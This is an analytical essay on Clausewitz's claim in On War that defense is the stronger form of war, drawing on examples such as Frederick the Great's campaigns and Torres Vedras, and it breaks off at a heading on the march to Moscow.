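# Clausewitz's argument that defense is the stronger form of war

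## What does Clausewitz claim, and in what words?

In *On War*, which his widow began to publish in 1832, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz argued that defense is the stronger form of war. He added that defense serves only a negative aim, keeping what one already has, so anyone who wants to gain something must use the weaker form, attack. He knew that the prevailing opinion was the opposite, and he blamed superficial writers for it.

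Clausewitz (1780–1831) had seen both attack and defense at first hand. According to the historian Christopher Bassford's *Clausewitz and His Works*, he became a cadet at twelve and saw combat at thirteen. In 1806 Napoleon shattered the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt, and two weeks later the French captured Clausewitz while he was covering the retreat. Prussia lost half its territory and people. When its king agreed to lend Napoleon a corps for the invasion of Russia in 1812, Clausewitz resigned and joined the Russians. He took part in their long retreat, fought at Borodino, and watched the French army fall apart on its way home. He also helped persuade the commander of the Prussian corps to abandon the French. In 1815 he was chief of staff of a corps that fought a rear-guard action at Wavre against a French force twice its size and kept it away from Waterloo.

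Clausewitz wrote most of *On War* in Berlin, where he ran the war college from 1818. In 1830 he sealed the manuscripts and returned to active service, and in November 1831 he died of cholera. His widow, Marie, put the papers in order with the help of her brother and some friends. Of the work's eight books, Book VI, on defense, is by far the longest, while Book VII, on attack, consists of sketches. In a note of July 1827 Clausewitz called the first six books a mass still without form, and in a later memorandum he dismissed Book VI as "a mere essay" that he would have completely remodeled.

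The main statement of the claim is in Book VI, and scholars still argue over what a revised Book VI would have looked like. But Clausewitz evidently did not intend to drop the book's central idea. In the same memorandum, he put it first in a list of propositions that he thought evident without much difficulty. It also appears in the first chapter of Book I, the only chapter he regarded as finished.

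### Waiting and taking

Clausewitz defines defense as warding off a blow. This requires waiting for the blow, and he makes that waiting the one mark of defense. An army in open country is therefore defending if it lets the enemy come on, and even an army behind earthworks is attacking if it is about to march out and seize the next valley.

Waiting can't be the whole of it, though. If one side did nothing but parry, only the other side would be making war, and for Clausewitz war takes two: in Book I he describes it as a collision of two hostile bodies and adds that pure endurance would not be war at all. So the defender has to return the blows. Infantry that holds a ridge and fires into the advancing ranks is already doing so. Hence his phrase for defense, "a shield formed of blows delivered with skill." (Why the defender should in the end go further and take the offensive himself is a separate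 argument.)

A defense can include a lot of attacking and still be a defense, because the definition applies at several levels. Clausewitz separates tactics, the use of armed forces in a battle, from strategy, the use of battles for the purpose of the war. In a battle, the defender holds a position and waits for the enemy to appear in front of it. In a campaign, he holds a theater of war, meaning a whole region with its roads, fortresses, supplies and people, and waits for the enemy to enter. In a war as a whole, he holds a country and waits for an invasion. Once the enemy has come, the defender can use any offensive means and still be on the defensive at the level above.

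Frederick the Great, the Prussian king whose campaigns supply many of the examples in *On War*, attacked an Austrian and Saxon army at Hohenfriedberg in 1745, just after it had crossed the mountains into Silesia. He was attacking in the battle but defending in the campaign, and Clausewitz lists it as an example of defense. At Bunzelwitz in 1761, Frederick dug in and waited to see whether anyone would assault him, which is defense in both battle and campaign. So one can't tell which side is on the defensive in a war from which side attacks in a particular battle.

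Clausewitz defines attack by its object, which is to take possession of something, usually territory, whether a single fortress or a whole country. Attackers also have to defend themselves when they stop to rest or wait for supplies, and they have to guard the road behind them. Clausewitz considers the return blow part of the idea of defense, but he regards the defending that an attacker does as only "a necessary evil," a burden that is one source of the weakness of attack.

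### Stronger, with the lesser aim

Clausewitz argues that the defender's aim of preserving is easier than the attacker's aim of conquering, largely because any time the attacker lets slip benefits the side already in possession. If both sides have equal means, defense is therefore easier than attack. But conquest adds to a side's means of making war and preservation does not, so he restates the point as one about the form of fighting, apart from what it gains: "the defensive form of war is in itself stronger than the offensive."

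Clausewitz uses "in itself" to mean with everything else equal. When he compares attack and defense in battle, he sets aside numbers, courage and discipline, because they work the same way for both sides and a general mostly has to accept them as they are.

Suppose two equally good armies of 20,000 men, under equally able generals, fight over a province that one holds and the other has come to take. Suppose also that out of ten such campaigns, each army would win three outright, and the other four would peter out with both armies exhausted and still in the field. The invader would take the province three times and the defender would keep it seven times, because a campaign that peters out leaves it in the defender's hands. Defense is "stronger" in the sense that the same force has a better chance of achieving its aim by defending than by attacking. The defender's aim is "negative" because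 success only preserves what he already has, while the invader's success gains him a province.

Clausewitz also thinks the defender has advantages in the fighting itself, because he knows the ground and can hide on it, among other things, so he would not expect the outright wins to split three and three. Without this second claim, it would be fair to object that the defender succeeds more often only because a draw counts as success for him. The two claims are worth keeping separate because evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

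Clausewitz argues that a commander who feels strong enough can use the weaker form, attack, to pursue the larger object. One who settles for the smaller object does so to get the benefit of the stronger form, defense. If attack were both the stronger form and the one with the larger object, he adds, nobody would ever defend. He thinks that generals know in practice that defense is stronger, even when they would rather attack. It is unheard of, he writes, for anyone with two theaters of war to attack in one with the weaker army and defend in the other with the stronger. He offers no cases and treats this as common knowledge.

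He also uses the claim in Book I to explain why armies at war spend much of their time doing nothing. This needs explaining because a delay that helps one side must hurt the other, so one of them should always want action now. Clausewitz answers that a side can want the fight to happen now without wanting to be the attacker. If A would do better to attack in four weeks than today, B would be glad to have A attack him today. But if B attacks today himself, he gives up the advantage of the defense, and that may hurt him more than waiting four weeks. So B waits too, although time is against him. This can explain most of the pauses in war only if the advantage is large, and Clausewitz says it is "much greater than may appear at first sight." The pauses alone don't show how large it is, since he also attributes them to commanders' poor information.

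Clausewitz claims that a given force finds it easier to defend than to attack, not that defenders usually win. Attackers tend to attack when they have more men or better ones. If the invader in the invented case had 60,000 men, he would probably take the province. That result is consistent with the claim, which implies only that the same 60,000 men would have found it easier still to hold the province.

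Clausewitz grants that attackers have had the advantage for whole periods. In the seventeenth century, when armies needed a long time to form up for battle, the side already in line had the advantage. Once troops learned to maneuver, attackers had it, until defenders took shelter behind rivers and on high ground. Attackers then learned to go around them. Defenders stretched their lines to prevent this, and attackers broke through the thin lines. In the most recent wars, he writes, defenders had responded by keeping their forces massed and, where possible, out of sight. He concludes that when a particular method of defense stops working, people mistake this for a failure of defense itself. He may be partly right, but his argument makes the claim hard to refute, because any period in which attackers do well can count as one in which defenders have not yet adapted.

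Clausewitz argues that because defense gains nothing, a commander should use it only as long as weakness compels him to, and abandon it once he is strong enough to pursue a positive aim. He thinks a war naturally begins on the defensive and ends on the offensive. He calls it absurd to fight a war in which victories serve only to ward off blows.

Clausewitz also rejects passivity, and he saw that readers might think he was recommending it. In Book VI he ranks ways of defending by how long the defender waits, from attacking the enemy at the border to retreating deep into the country, and he holds that the defense gains strength at each stage. But he immediately denies that the most passive defense would be the best, because waiting postpones the resistance without weakening it. He assumes a defender with an army hardened to war, fortresses that can withstand a siege, a loyal population, and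 a general who waits by choice, not because he doesn't know what to do. In Book I, he qualifies the superiority of the defensive with the words "rightly understood" in brackets.

### Why war begins with the defender

Clausewitz discusses defense before attack, and in Book VI, chapter 7, he justifies this order by arguing that war begins with the defender. The attacker's object is to take possession of something, not to fight, so if nobody resists him, there is no war. The defender's object is to ward off the attacker, which is itself fighting.

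Clausewitz even argues that war begins with the defender. An invader who crosses the border with an army, rather than sending officials with proclamations, has so far only brought his weapons along. The defender commits the first act that fits the concept of war when he gathers troops and positions them to fight. Clausewitz makes the same point two chapters earlier, where he writes that "a conqueror is always a lover of peace" because he would much rather enter the country unopposed. He adds that Napoleon always described himself this way.

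Clausewitz assigns no blame here. He says that he is analyzing an abstract case, not an actual war, and that the analysis is meant for theorists, not generals. The rules for defending depend on how people attack, and the rules for attacking depend on how people defend, so a theory of the two needs a starting point outside that circle. He finds it in the defender, who knows before learning anything about the enemy's plans that someone may advance to take his land. That is enough for him to begin placing his forces, and until he does, the attacker has nothing to plan against. After that each adapts to the other, and the theorist can follow them for as long as doing so yields anything new. The one practical conclusion is that the side that expects to have to defend itself, usually the weaker one, should always be armed so that it can't be taken by surprise.

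The obvious objection is that an army marching across a border is already threatening force, and people give way because of that threat. Clausewitz's argument is weak as an account of how wars start, but it holds up better as a point about aims, provided the attacker wants something the other side could hand over. Clausewitz takes this for granted. His standard attacker wants territory and has no need to fight anyone who gives it up.

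## Why does waiting help the defender?

The first reason Clausewitz gives, in *Offence and Defence*, the opening chapter of Book VI, is that unused time benefits the side in possession. The defender, he writes, "reaps where he has not sowed." An invader who wants a province must act to take it. If he spends June arguing with his allies and July waiting for flour, the province still belongs to the defender in August, even if the defender has done nothing in the meantime.

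Clausewitz blames the attacker's pauses on misjudgment, fear and laziness. He thinks such pauses saved Prussia from ruin more than once in the Seven Years' War (1756–63), when Frederick the Great was fighting Austria, Russia and France at the same time.

Clausewitz compares the defender's advantage to that of a landholder in a lawsuit and cites a Latin proverb, *beati sunt possidentes*, "blessed are those in possession." Someone who sues for a field has to prove a better right to it. If he runs out of money or the evidence is evenly balanced, the holder keeps the field.

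The proverb applies to whoever possesses a thing, rightfully or not, and Clausewitz applies it to war in the same way. One of his examples of defense is Mollwitz, a battle that Frederick fought in April 1741 in Silesia, an Austrian province he had invaded less than four months earlier. Frederick was the defender because he now held the province and the Austrians had to come and take it back. An invader can gain the defender's advantage that quickly. In Book I, Clausewitz imagines an invader who wants one province, takes it and stops, after which only the loser has to act.

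The comparison with the law is limited because a court protects the holder of a field, while the holder of a province has to protect it himself, and the other side can try again as often as its strength allows. The size of the advantage also depends on how much time the attacker loses through mistakes, fear and idleness. An attacker who lost none this way would give the defender only the pauses for rest and supplies that no army can avoid.

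### Would anyone defend if attack were stronger?

Clausewitz also argues indirectly that if attack were both the stronger form of war and the one with the larger aim, nobody would ever defend. But commanders do defend, especially those with weaker forces.

The argument is somewhat persuasive. A general with 10,000 men who faces 20,000 would be foolish to wait if he had one chance in five of success by attacking and one in ten by defending. If he is free to advance and waits anyway, he presumably thinks defending gives him the better chance.

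But that only shows what he thinks. Generals learn from the same books and from one another, so they can all be wrong together. Their shared opinion is still some evidence, because they risk their armies on it and because, according to Clausewitz, they would rather attack. But anyone who accepts the habits of generals as evidence must also accept them in periods when generals favor the offensive.

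It also matters whether the general is free to advance. An army without wagons or bridging equipment may be unable to invade but still able to hold a town. Other defenders are defending only because the enemy moved first. And a state that wants nothing from its neighbor has no use for the larger object of attack. Clausewitz could reply that if attack were the stronger form, such a state would still protect itself by striking first, as some states do. But a contented state has another reason to wait. The enemy may never come, in which case the state avoids war altogether, whichever form of fighting is stronger.

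Clausewitz's best evidence comes from generals who both attacked and defended. Frederick attacked at Hohenfriedberg in 1745. Sixteen years later, in the same theater of war, he dug in at Bunzelwitz because, Clausewitz says, the enemy's numbers forced him to. Napoleon usually attacked his enemy directly. But when he became outnumbered in August and September 1813, he moved back and forth as if in a cage, and in October he took shelter at Leipzig in an angle between rivers. Both men liked to attack and had armies that could do it, so neither temperament nor a lack of means explains the change very well. They seem to have believed that a smaller army has a better chance if it waits. But Clausewitz chose these two examples, and Frederick is a mixed case because in 1757 he attacked much larger armies and beat them.

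Clausewitz observes that a general with two theaters of war never attacks with his weaker army and defends with his stronger one, but this proves less than he thinks. Suppose that neither form had any advantage in the fighting itself. A general who wanted to gain a province in the west and keep one in the east would still send his larger army west, because he needs a victory there, while a draw is enough in the east. The possessor's advantage alone can therefore explain the practice. The indirect argument as a whole supports the claim that keeping is easier than taking. On whether defenders also fight at an advantage, it provides evidence of what many generals believed but doesn't establish that they were right.

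### Four ways of waiting

Clausewitz's ranking of defenses by how long the defender waits, in chapter 8 of Book VI, has four steps.

The defender can attack as soon as the enemy enters the theater of war, as Frederick did at Hohenfriedberg. He then waits very little, so he is certain to face a battle and has to win it against an army at full strength. Clausewitz points out that the Austrians at Hohenfriedberg had only just come down from the mountains, so neither fatigue nor detachments could have weakened them noticeably.

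The defender can instead take up a position near the frontier, wait until the enemy comes looking for a battle, and then attack. Clausewitz's example is Rossbach, in November 1757, where a French and German army tried to march around Frederick's camp and he attacked it on the march. The defender may gain only a few days this way, or none, but the battle is no longer certain, because an invader who has to go and find his opponent may decide not to fight.

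In the third method, the defender stays in his position until the enemy assaults it. This tests the invader's resolve again. Clausewitz says that many generals have marched up to a strong position and given up at the last moment or after a single attempt. At Bunzelwitz in 1761, an Austrian and a Russian army, together far larger than Frederick's, faced his camp for some weeks, and then the Russians marched away without an assault. If the enemy does attack, the defender fights on ground he has prepared.

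The last method is to withdraw into the interior of the country. The invader has to follow, leaving troops behind to besiege fortresses and garrison towns, and he arrives with a smaller and more tired army than he had at the border. He also needs more resolve to attack than at the frontier, because a defeat would now be more dangerous. A hesitant general may decide that the land he has already occupied is enough, and the defender can gain months.

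Clausewitz argues that each successive method strengthens the defense but makes the defender sacrifice more. Even if the defender fights at the border, the enemy is already on his land, which wouldn't have happened if he had invaded first. If he waits for the enemy to come to him, he loses more land and more time. If he waits for an assault, he lets the enemy decide when to fight, and the enemy may hold what he has taken for as long as he likes. If he withdraws inland, he gives up whole provinces.

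A defender accepts losing territory because the harm comes later. The loss of a province means fewer recruits and less grain next year, but it does not shrink the army today. In Clausewitz's words, the defender "borrows, as every one must who is too poor" for his circumstances. A commander should therefore wait only until he is strong enough. He often has little choice, though. A long retreat requires a large country or a helpful ally behind the army, and when the two sides are very unequal, the difference in numbers usually determines what he does.

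In the first three methods, the defender stands at the frontier or in his position and succeeds if nothing happens, but in the last he has withdrawn inland, so the invader holds the land and would keep it if nothing happened. Clausewitz says the land is only lent to the invader, but the defender still has to take it back. He has given up the possessor's advantage and relies instead on the invader weakening faster than he does. Clausewitz uses "waiting" for both, which makes it easy to miss that a defender can have one advantage without the other.

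### Torres Vedras

Clausewitz's example of an enemy worn down without battle is the campaign in Portugal in the winter of 1810–11. The French marshal Masséna had invaded with about 65,000 men. Wellington, who commanded the British and Portuguese forces, beat him at Buçaco in September but retreated toward Lisbon anyway. There his engineers had spent most of a year secretly building the Lines of Torres Vedras, a chain of hilltop forts that covered the roads and one another. When the French arrived in October, 126 of the forts were ready. About 30,000 men, most of them Portuguese, held them, so Wellington could keep his best troops free to move. The people north of the Lines had orders to leave and to destroy any food they couldn't carry.

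Masséna tested one outpost, failed, and waited a month in front of the Lines. In mid-November he fell back to Santarém, farther up the Tagus. As Charles Oman relates in *A History of the Peninsular War. Vol. IV* (1911), he took up a strong position there and hoped that Wellington would attack it. Masséna believed he had lost at Buçaco because he had been too bold in attacking a strong position, and he wanted Wellington to make the same mistake. Wellington decided to rely on hunger. On December 2 he wrote to Lord Liverpool, the war secretary in London, that he didn't intend to risk a general battle on worse ground than the Lines.

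For more than three months, two experienced generals each waited for the other to attack, much as one would expect from Clausewitz's theory. Holding the country around Santarém did Masséna little good because he couldn't feed his army there. Wellington had the sea behind him and a navy that controlled it. By January 1, according to the popular history writer Mike Phifer, Masséna was down to 46,600 fit soldiers and was losing another 500 a week to hunger, sickness and Portuguese guerrillas. In March, what Oman called "the sword of famine" drove him out of Portugal.

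Both sides waited, so waiting alone can't explain why Wellington won. It helped the side that was better supplied. That will often be the defender, who is close to his own supplies, but a better-supplied attacker would benefit from waiting instead.

Clausewitz goes too far when he writes that the defenders' fighting did nothing to weaken Masséna's army. The French lost about 4,000 men at Buçaco before they reached the Lines, and *The Peninsular War guerrilla and its antecedents* (2019) counts irregular resistance, along with scorched earth, among the causes of their defeat. Clausewitz himself explains in the same chapter that hunger isn't enough, because a starving invader turns back only when an army stands between him and the next supplies. Without the forts and the troops in them, Masséna could have spent the winter in Lisbon.

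The plan caused terrible suffering, much of it among people who had no say in it. By some estimates, 40,000 of the Portuguese who took refuge behind the Lines died. *A vila e o concelho de Santarém sob a invasão francesa*, a study of the town of Santarém and its surrounding district, describes flight, killings, famine, epidemics, burned property and the loss of the oxen north of the Lines. Clausewitz pictures the defender as borrowing from his own future, which leaves out the possibility that the general benefits while villagers bear the losses.

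### When should the defender stop waiting?

A defender at the frontier can wait for as long as the enemy does, but one who has withdrawn inland must eventually act to recover the ground he gave up. Clausewitz says the withdrawn defender should put off the decision while he is gaining strength and the invader is losing it, and act when this shift in his favor stops.

Suppose 60,000 invaders follow 45,000 defenders into the interior. For three months the invaders lose 6,000 men a month and the defenders 1,000, which brings both armies to 42,000. In the fourth month the invaders settle into winter quarters and lose only 1,000, while the defenders, cut off from the occupied provinces, lose 4,000. The defenders now have 38,000 men against the invaders' 41,000. Their best time to act was the end of the third month, when waiting another month would no longer improve the balance. This would have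 been true even if they had still had the smaller army then.

That moment is much easier to find in an invented table of losses than during a campaign. Clausewitz offers only a rough sign, which is that if the defender can't stop the enemy from wintering in the territory he has seized, that territory is usually lost, and he immediately names Torres Vedras as an exception. In Book I he also says that commanders tend to overestimate their opponents, which suggests that a defender who watches for the right moment will more often act too late than too early.

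Clausewitz wasn't consistent about whether a weak defender can win simply by lasting longer. In Book I he says that he can, and cites Frederick, whose enemies made peace after seven years because the war had required far more effort than they expected. In Book VIII he retracts most of this. Equal losses hurt the weaker side more. If armies of 60,000 and 30,000 each lose 10,000 men, the stronger side's advantage grows from 2:1 to 2.5:1. The defender has usually lost territory as well, and if he only parries, one of the attacks is likely to succeed eventually. Clausewitz now says that when the stronger side made peace from exhaustion, the reason was the indecision so common in war, which can't be the basis for a general theory of defense.

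The later view seems to me better on arithmetic grounds, and it leads Clausewitz to state the purpose of waiting plainly.

 

Clausewitz argues that even a weak side should wait for better times only if it has reason to expect them. He imagines a small state at odds with a much stronger one and certain that its position will get worse every year. If war is unavoidable, the small state should attack now. Attacking gives it no advantage in the fighting and may even make the disparity worse, but next year would be worse still. It should wait only if it is sure that the enemy is about to attack anyway, because then it can have the benefit of defending without losing time.

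### Attackers who did not want to fight

Many invaders have given up without a serious battle. Clausewitz thinks most of these attacks failed because the attacker lacked the will to press them, and he warns against crediting the defender's mountains, rivers and clever positions. The attacker's government wanted little from the war, or feared making new enemies, or didn't want its allies to grow too strong. A show of resistance was often enough to stop such an attack.

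Clausewitz describes how such a campaign usually goes. The invader pushes the defender back a little way and finds that a decisive battle would be too risky. He stops and acts as if he had made a conquest and the other side now had to attack. He blames insurmountable obstacles and a lack of support from his allies. Then the weather turns and he goes home for the winter. No general likes to report that he was afraid of losing, so historians repeat his excuses, and later critics build theories on them.

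Napoleon marched straight through his opponents' elaborate arrangements and looked for battle, because he was confident of winning it. When they had relied on those arrangements and neglected to make themselves strong enough for the battle, he broke through easily. The Austrian commander Daun, whom Frederick faced for years, was more cautious, and strong positions could stop him. Clausewitz thought it would be folly to try against Napoleon what the Prussians had dared to try against Daun. He applied this even to Bunzelwitz, his own example of the third method. He thought Frederick's position there was wise against the generals Frederick was facing, but that Napoleon would soon have broken through it.

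Waiting gains the defender much less against a determined enemy. Clausewitz's main reason for waiting longer at the frontier or in a prepared position was that the enemy might lose his nerve. If the enemy won't, the defender still has his ground and his preparations, but he should expect an assault. A retreat inland depends less on the enemy's nerve, because a determined army still needs food and may march farther from its supplies. Napoleon was determined in 1812, and he lost most of his army on the way to Moscow.

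## How do ground and surprise favor the defender?

A defender who faces a determined enemy has to beat him in battle, and Clausewitz thinks the defender has the better chance there too. This claim is about the fighting itself, so it doesn't depend on the possessor's advantage.

In chapter 2 of Book VI, Clausewitz writes that three things decide battles, apart from numbers and the quality of the troops: surprise, ground, and attack from several sides. A general achieves surprise when he has many more men at some point than the enemy expected to meet there. Ground can block an army's way and hide troops. An attack from several sides puts men under fire from two directions and makes them fear that they can't escape.

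Clausewitz argues that the defender has all the advantage of ground and most of the advantage of surprise and of attack from several sides. The attacker can surprise the opposing army as a whole, but only once. After that he is usually easier to see, because he has to approach by roads and paths, while the defender can keep his main forces hidden behind a wood or a hill until he needs them. The defender can therefore surprise different parts of the attacking army throughout the battle. Only the attacker can march around the entire opposing army, because he is moving and the defender is more or less fixed. But a brigade that pushes ahead of its neighbors exposes its flanks, and the defender can then hit it from the front and the side with troops it hadn't seen.

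Most of the advantage that ground and surprise give the defender depends on concealment. Clausewitz says that reconnaissance had become almost impossible in his day and that scouts seldom learned much. If the attacker could see the defender's reserves as well as the defender sees the attacker's columns, the defender would lose most of his surprises and much of his ability to attack from several sides, which Clausewitz derives from surprise. He would still have cover from fire and the obstacles in front of him.

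At Liegnitz, in August 1760, Frederick the Great moved his army during the night from a position it had just taken up. The Austrian general Laudon, who was coming to attack, met Frederick's army where he didn't expect it and lost 10,000 men and 70 guns. Clausewitz describes the battle in a chapter on surprise in Book III and attributes much of the outcome to chance. By Frederick's own account, he moved because he didn't like the old position.

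### The model defensive battle

In chapter 9 of Book VI, Clausewitz sketches how a general should use these advantages together. In his example, a defender with 40,000 men chooses his ground in advance and gets to know it. He digs in at the most important points, fortifies villages, places his guns, and levels the paths behind the front so that troops can move quickly. A small part of his army holds the front, where trenches and other obstacles allow it to inflict heavy losses. Every unit down to the battalion keeps a reserve, so attackers who take one trench find more troops behind it. The defender gives ground slowly and strikes back where he can.

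The defender also keeps a fifth to a quarter of his army, or 8,000 to 10,000 men in an army of 40,000, far to the rear. This reserve stays out of range and, if possible, beyond the reach of any turning movement, a march around the flank to strike an army from the side or from behind. The defender "casts a contented look at the battle" (J. J. Graham's translation, Project Gutenberg) until late in the fighting, when the attacker's plan is clear and most of the attacker's troops are engaged. He then sends the reserve against one part of the attacking army.

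The timing matters because a reserve of 10,000 men can't beat an army of 50,000 whose general can still move it freely. But if 42,000 of the attackers are already fighting along the front, their general can't pull many of them out in time, and the reserve may have to face only the 8,000 who have marched around the flank. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy's Verities*, a series on the combat theory of the American military historian Trevor Dupuy, the side that commits its last reserves first gives up the initiative, probably for good. The attacker is more likely to make that mistake because he has to break through. But he can keep a reserve too, and Clausewitz's sketch works much less well if he does.

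Clausewitz admits that a defending army runs a particular risk of losing its line of retreat, but he thinks the danger seldom lasts beyond the first night. He also insists that a defensive battle can produce as great a victory as an offensive one, though he grants that history offers few examples. His explanation is that defenders usually have the weaker army and are content to survive. This is plausible, but it means the claim rests mainly on his sketch of such a battle.

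### Surprise and distance in a campaign

Surprise is harder to achieve in a campaign than in a battle. Armies in Clausewitz's time took months to assemble, and their supply depots and long marches revealed where they were going. A general could gain a day's march on his enemy fairly easily, but Clausewitz finds very few cases in which this led to a great result. In July 1760 Frederick suddenly left Dresden to attack an Austrian corps, then turned back against the city. He gained nothing and lost the fortress of Glatz in the meantime.

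When a surprise on this scale does succeed, though, it can achieve far more than a surprise in battle. In chapter 3 of Book VI, Clausewitz says that it "often finishes the war at one stroke." He gives this advantage to the attacker but discounts it because the victim must first make a great and unusual mistake. *Co-Opting Clausewitz* (Smith, 2023) describes surprise as the one factor that Clausewitz thought distinctly favors the attacker, and adds that it works mainly at the tactical level. That fits poorly with chapter 2, where Clausewitz gives the attacker one surprise in a battle and the defender all the others.

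Clausewitz seems to give too little weight to the attacker's use of surprise. States make great mistakes, and his own examples include Silesia, which Frederick invaded in 1740 when nobody expected a war. He doesn't count Saxony in 1756 or Russia in 1812 as surprises, because those states had merely been slow to prepare, but an invader benefits just as much when the victim is slow. The balance can also change with technology. A later editor of *On War* noted that railways, steamships and telegraphs had enormously changed how practical and important surprise was.

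Distance can also help a defender fight two invading armies one at a time. Suppose he has 60,000 men and stands midway between two armies of 40,000 each, which are six days' march apart. He marches west, and both invaders march toward him at the same speed as his own army. He meets the western army after a day and a half, while the eastern one is still three days away, so he has three days to win with 60,000 men against 40,000. Soldiers call the middle army's shorter distances "interior lines."

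On a battlefield a few thousand yards wide, interior lines save very little time. They save more over longer distances, where Clausewitz adds that an army can nearly always hide a movement for at least a day. But the defender has to win his first battle quickly, because if the western army avoids him for several days, the eastern one will arrive behind him.

Invaders often had to divide their forces because a single road couldn't supply them all. In February 1814 Napoleon, then defending France, caught Blücher's army spread over three days' march along the Marne. He beat it one part at a time and inflicted losses close to those of a great battle. Clausewitz attributes this to surprise, helped by luck, since Napoleon didn't know how exposed Blücher was.

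A defender can usually keep his own army together. If the invader passes him by on another road, the defender can march against him a few days later with his whole force. He can't wait that long if the road leads to an unguarded depot, an unprepared fortress or the capital.

Attacking from several sides helps an invader less across a theater of war than it would in a battle. Nobody can fire from one end of a theater to the other, and armies can rarely block every way out of so large a space. The invader can still threaten the defender's supply lines, but he has to swing wide to reach them, and the farther he departs from his direct route, the more he exposes his own. This threat matters little at the start of a campaign, when both armies are near their depots, and more later, when the invader has the longer roads to protect. Clausewitz says in Book V that raiders might capture a convoy, but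 that they seriously endanger supply lines only when these are very long or badly placed.

Clausewitz thinks a converging attack promises more brilliant results and interior lines safer ones, and he calls the two nearly even. That is enough to deny the attacker a general advantage, but he does not claim that interior lines are better. In chapter 6, however, he credits the defender with a natural advantage in surprise and in attack from several sides, in strategy as well as in tactics, though his own chapters don't support this for strategy.

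### How methods of defense wear out

Clausewitz thought that many officers of his day were generalizing from a bad kind of defense when they believed that a general who let the enemy attack him had already half lost the battle. In the later eighteenth century, armies often stretched themselves along a chain of hills and relied on the steep slopes in front. Clausewitz compares such an army to a piece of work on an embroidery frame. Because it had to hold every point, it had no troops left with which to surprise the enemy.

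A general defending mountains might make the mistake of spreading his army over ten or fifteen strong posts that together seemed to form a solid barrier. An attacker could mass his army against one of them and break through even if its men fought superbly, and the other posts would then no longer matter. Clausewitz thought the Austrians and Prussians had done this in the Vosges in 1793 and 1794.

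In the Thirty Years' War (1618–48), armies took so long to draw up for battle that the defender, who had already done so, had a great advantage. By Clausewitz's count, attackers had gained the upper hand three times since then, and each time defenders changed their method. In the latest method, defenders kept most of their troops massed and hidden, as in the model battle.

Clausewitz usefully warns against judging defense by an outdated method. Someone who has seen a thin line collapse may still know nothing about how well an army can defend with a large reserve behind a hill.

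The account is less reliable as history. Clausewitz retells part of it in chapter 15, on mountain warfare, but there the slow drawing up of armies helps the attacker. An army in long lines could hardly rearrange itself once it had formed, so the attacker, who formed last, could fit his line to the defender's and gain a general superiority. Both accounts could be right, since much depends on whether the defender can interfere while the attacker is forming. But if the same slowness can explain an advantage for either side, the history is weak evidence about which side is stronger.

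If outdated defensive methods explain every success by attackers, outdated offensive methods could explain every success by defenders. Clausewitz therefore needs an advantage that defenders have in every period and attackers lack. He finds it in terrain, writing that the defender is "always certain of the assistance of ground."

### What would "ground" have to mean?

Clausewitz's chapters on mountains show that difficult ground can also hurt the defender. A small post on a steep slope can delay a whole army, because the way around it is slow. But a large army that wants a decisive victory has to see the enemy and move its reserves, and mountains make both harder. He writes that a Spanish army that feels strong enough for a great battle should wait behind the river Ebro rather than divide itself among fifteen passes in the Pyrenees. Forests, in his view, also can help or hurt. A defender with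 a wood in front of him fights like a blind man against someone who can see, while a wood behind him hides his reserves and covers his retreat.

Ground helps the defender only if it hinders the attacker more than the defender. A hill often does, because it is hard to climb under fire and an army loses the use of it by advancing. But if both armies want to fight on the plain below, the hill doesn't help the army that has to come down from it. Clausewitz gives Hohenfriedberg as an example.

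Clausewitz traces every effect of ground on fighting to three properties: it obstructs movement, blocks the view, and protects troops from fire. New technology could weaken each of them. Better bridging equipment makes a river easier to cross, aircraft and drones can look behind a hill, and heavier shells can destroy a trench. If "ground" means hills, rivers and woods, it is not guaranteed always to restore the defender's advantage.

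The claim that ground favors the defender is more plausible if "ground" means any surroundings that the defender can learn and prepare in advance and the attacker has to enter. Much of what Clausewitz says fits this wider meaning. He thinks that even unremarkable ground helps someone who knows it, and his model defender works hard to improve his position. An article on the war in Ukraine in Military Strategy Magazine likewise includes fortifications, but not terrain, in its list of four advantages of defending.

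With this wider meaning, though, the advantage no longer belongs to every defender. A defender who has had no time to prepare has little of it, and an invader who stops and digs in soon gains some. The advantage also doesn't help against an attacker who can do his damage from outside the prepared area.

Good ground may help the defender without making defense the stronger form of war. Clausewitz infers in a single sentence that because the defender is certain of some help, he is generally superior, but a trench can be useful in every period and still be outweighed by a new means of attack. According to the Belfer Center's *Offense, Defense, and War*, a collection on offense-defense theory, the relative ease of attacking and defending varies with geography, technology and other factors.

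Clausewitz thought it unlikely that attackers would find a powerful new means, because war had already become simple and natural. He also doubted that long fortified lines would return, since a line is worthless without heavy fire to protect it and an army could cover only a short stretch. Within a century, machine guns and modern artillery had made such lines possible, and armies were holding trenches from Switzerland to the sea. He was wrong about the lines, but the new weapons had strengthened the defense.

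## Why does an attack weaken as it advances?

Trenches and good ground help a defender where he stands. Clausewitz thinks distance also helps the defender, because an invading army usually loses strength with every march into enemy country. He explains this in Book VII, mainly in chapters 4, 5 and 22.

The invader loses men to battle and sickness, as any army does, but he also has to leave healthy men behind. Suppose a fortress beside his road has a garrison of 5,000, half of them militia and convalescents who couldn't serve in the field. Holding it takes only 2,500 men from the defender's field army. The invader can't let 5,000 enemies roam behind him, so he has to surround the fortress, which Clausewitz estimates takes about twice as many men as the garrison has. The invader's field army loses the use of about 10,000 men, roughly four times as many as the defender's.

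The road home also needs more guards as it gets longer, because in enemy country a raid can come from anywhere. Conquered provinces may supply food, but fresh soldiers have to come from home. Clausewitz compares a conquering army to a lamp whose flame shrinks as the oil sinks away from it.

As the attack advances, the threatened government makes greater efforts, its people may take up arms, and other states may come to its help. The winning side tends to relax because the danger seems to have passed.

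### Retreating on purpose

A defender can make all this worse for the invader by withdrawing into the interior, which Clausewitz discusses in chapter 25 of Book VI. The retreating army marches toward its own depots and reinforcements and uses up local supplies on the way, leaving the pursuers trampled fields and muddy brooks. It repairs bridges, crosses them and then destroys them. The pursuers also have to find out where the retreating army is going next.

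Each day the retreating defender's rear guard makes a stand and leaves just before the fight turns against it. Clausewitz thinks both sides' losses in these fights are about equal, because the defender loses some prisoners but the attacker has to advance against good positions. This kind of retreat works only for an undefeated army. After a lost battle, a long retreat can destroy even the best army.

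A larger invading army suffers more from the march. Clausewitz says that 3,000 men chasing 2,000 can catch them and force them back again within hours, while armies a hundred times that size may need a day or two to do the same. By his estimate, 100,000 men also take twice as long as 50,000 to assemble, halt and draw their rations, and the land they occupy can't feed them.

A planned retreat works best in a thinly farmed country with a loyal people and bad weather. Besides giving up provinces, the defender risks his army's confidence, because soldiers and civilians usually can't tell one from a flight.

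### The march to Moscow

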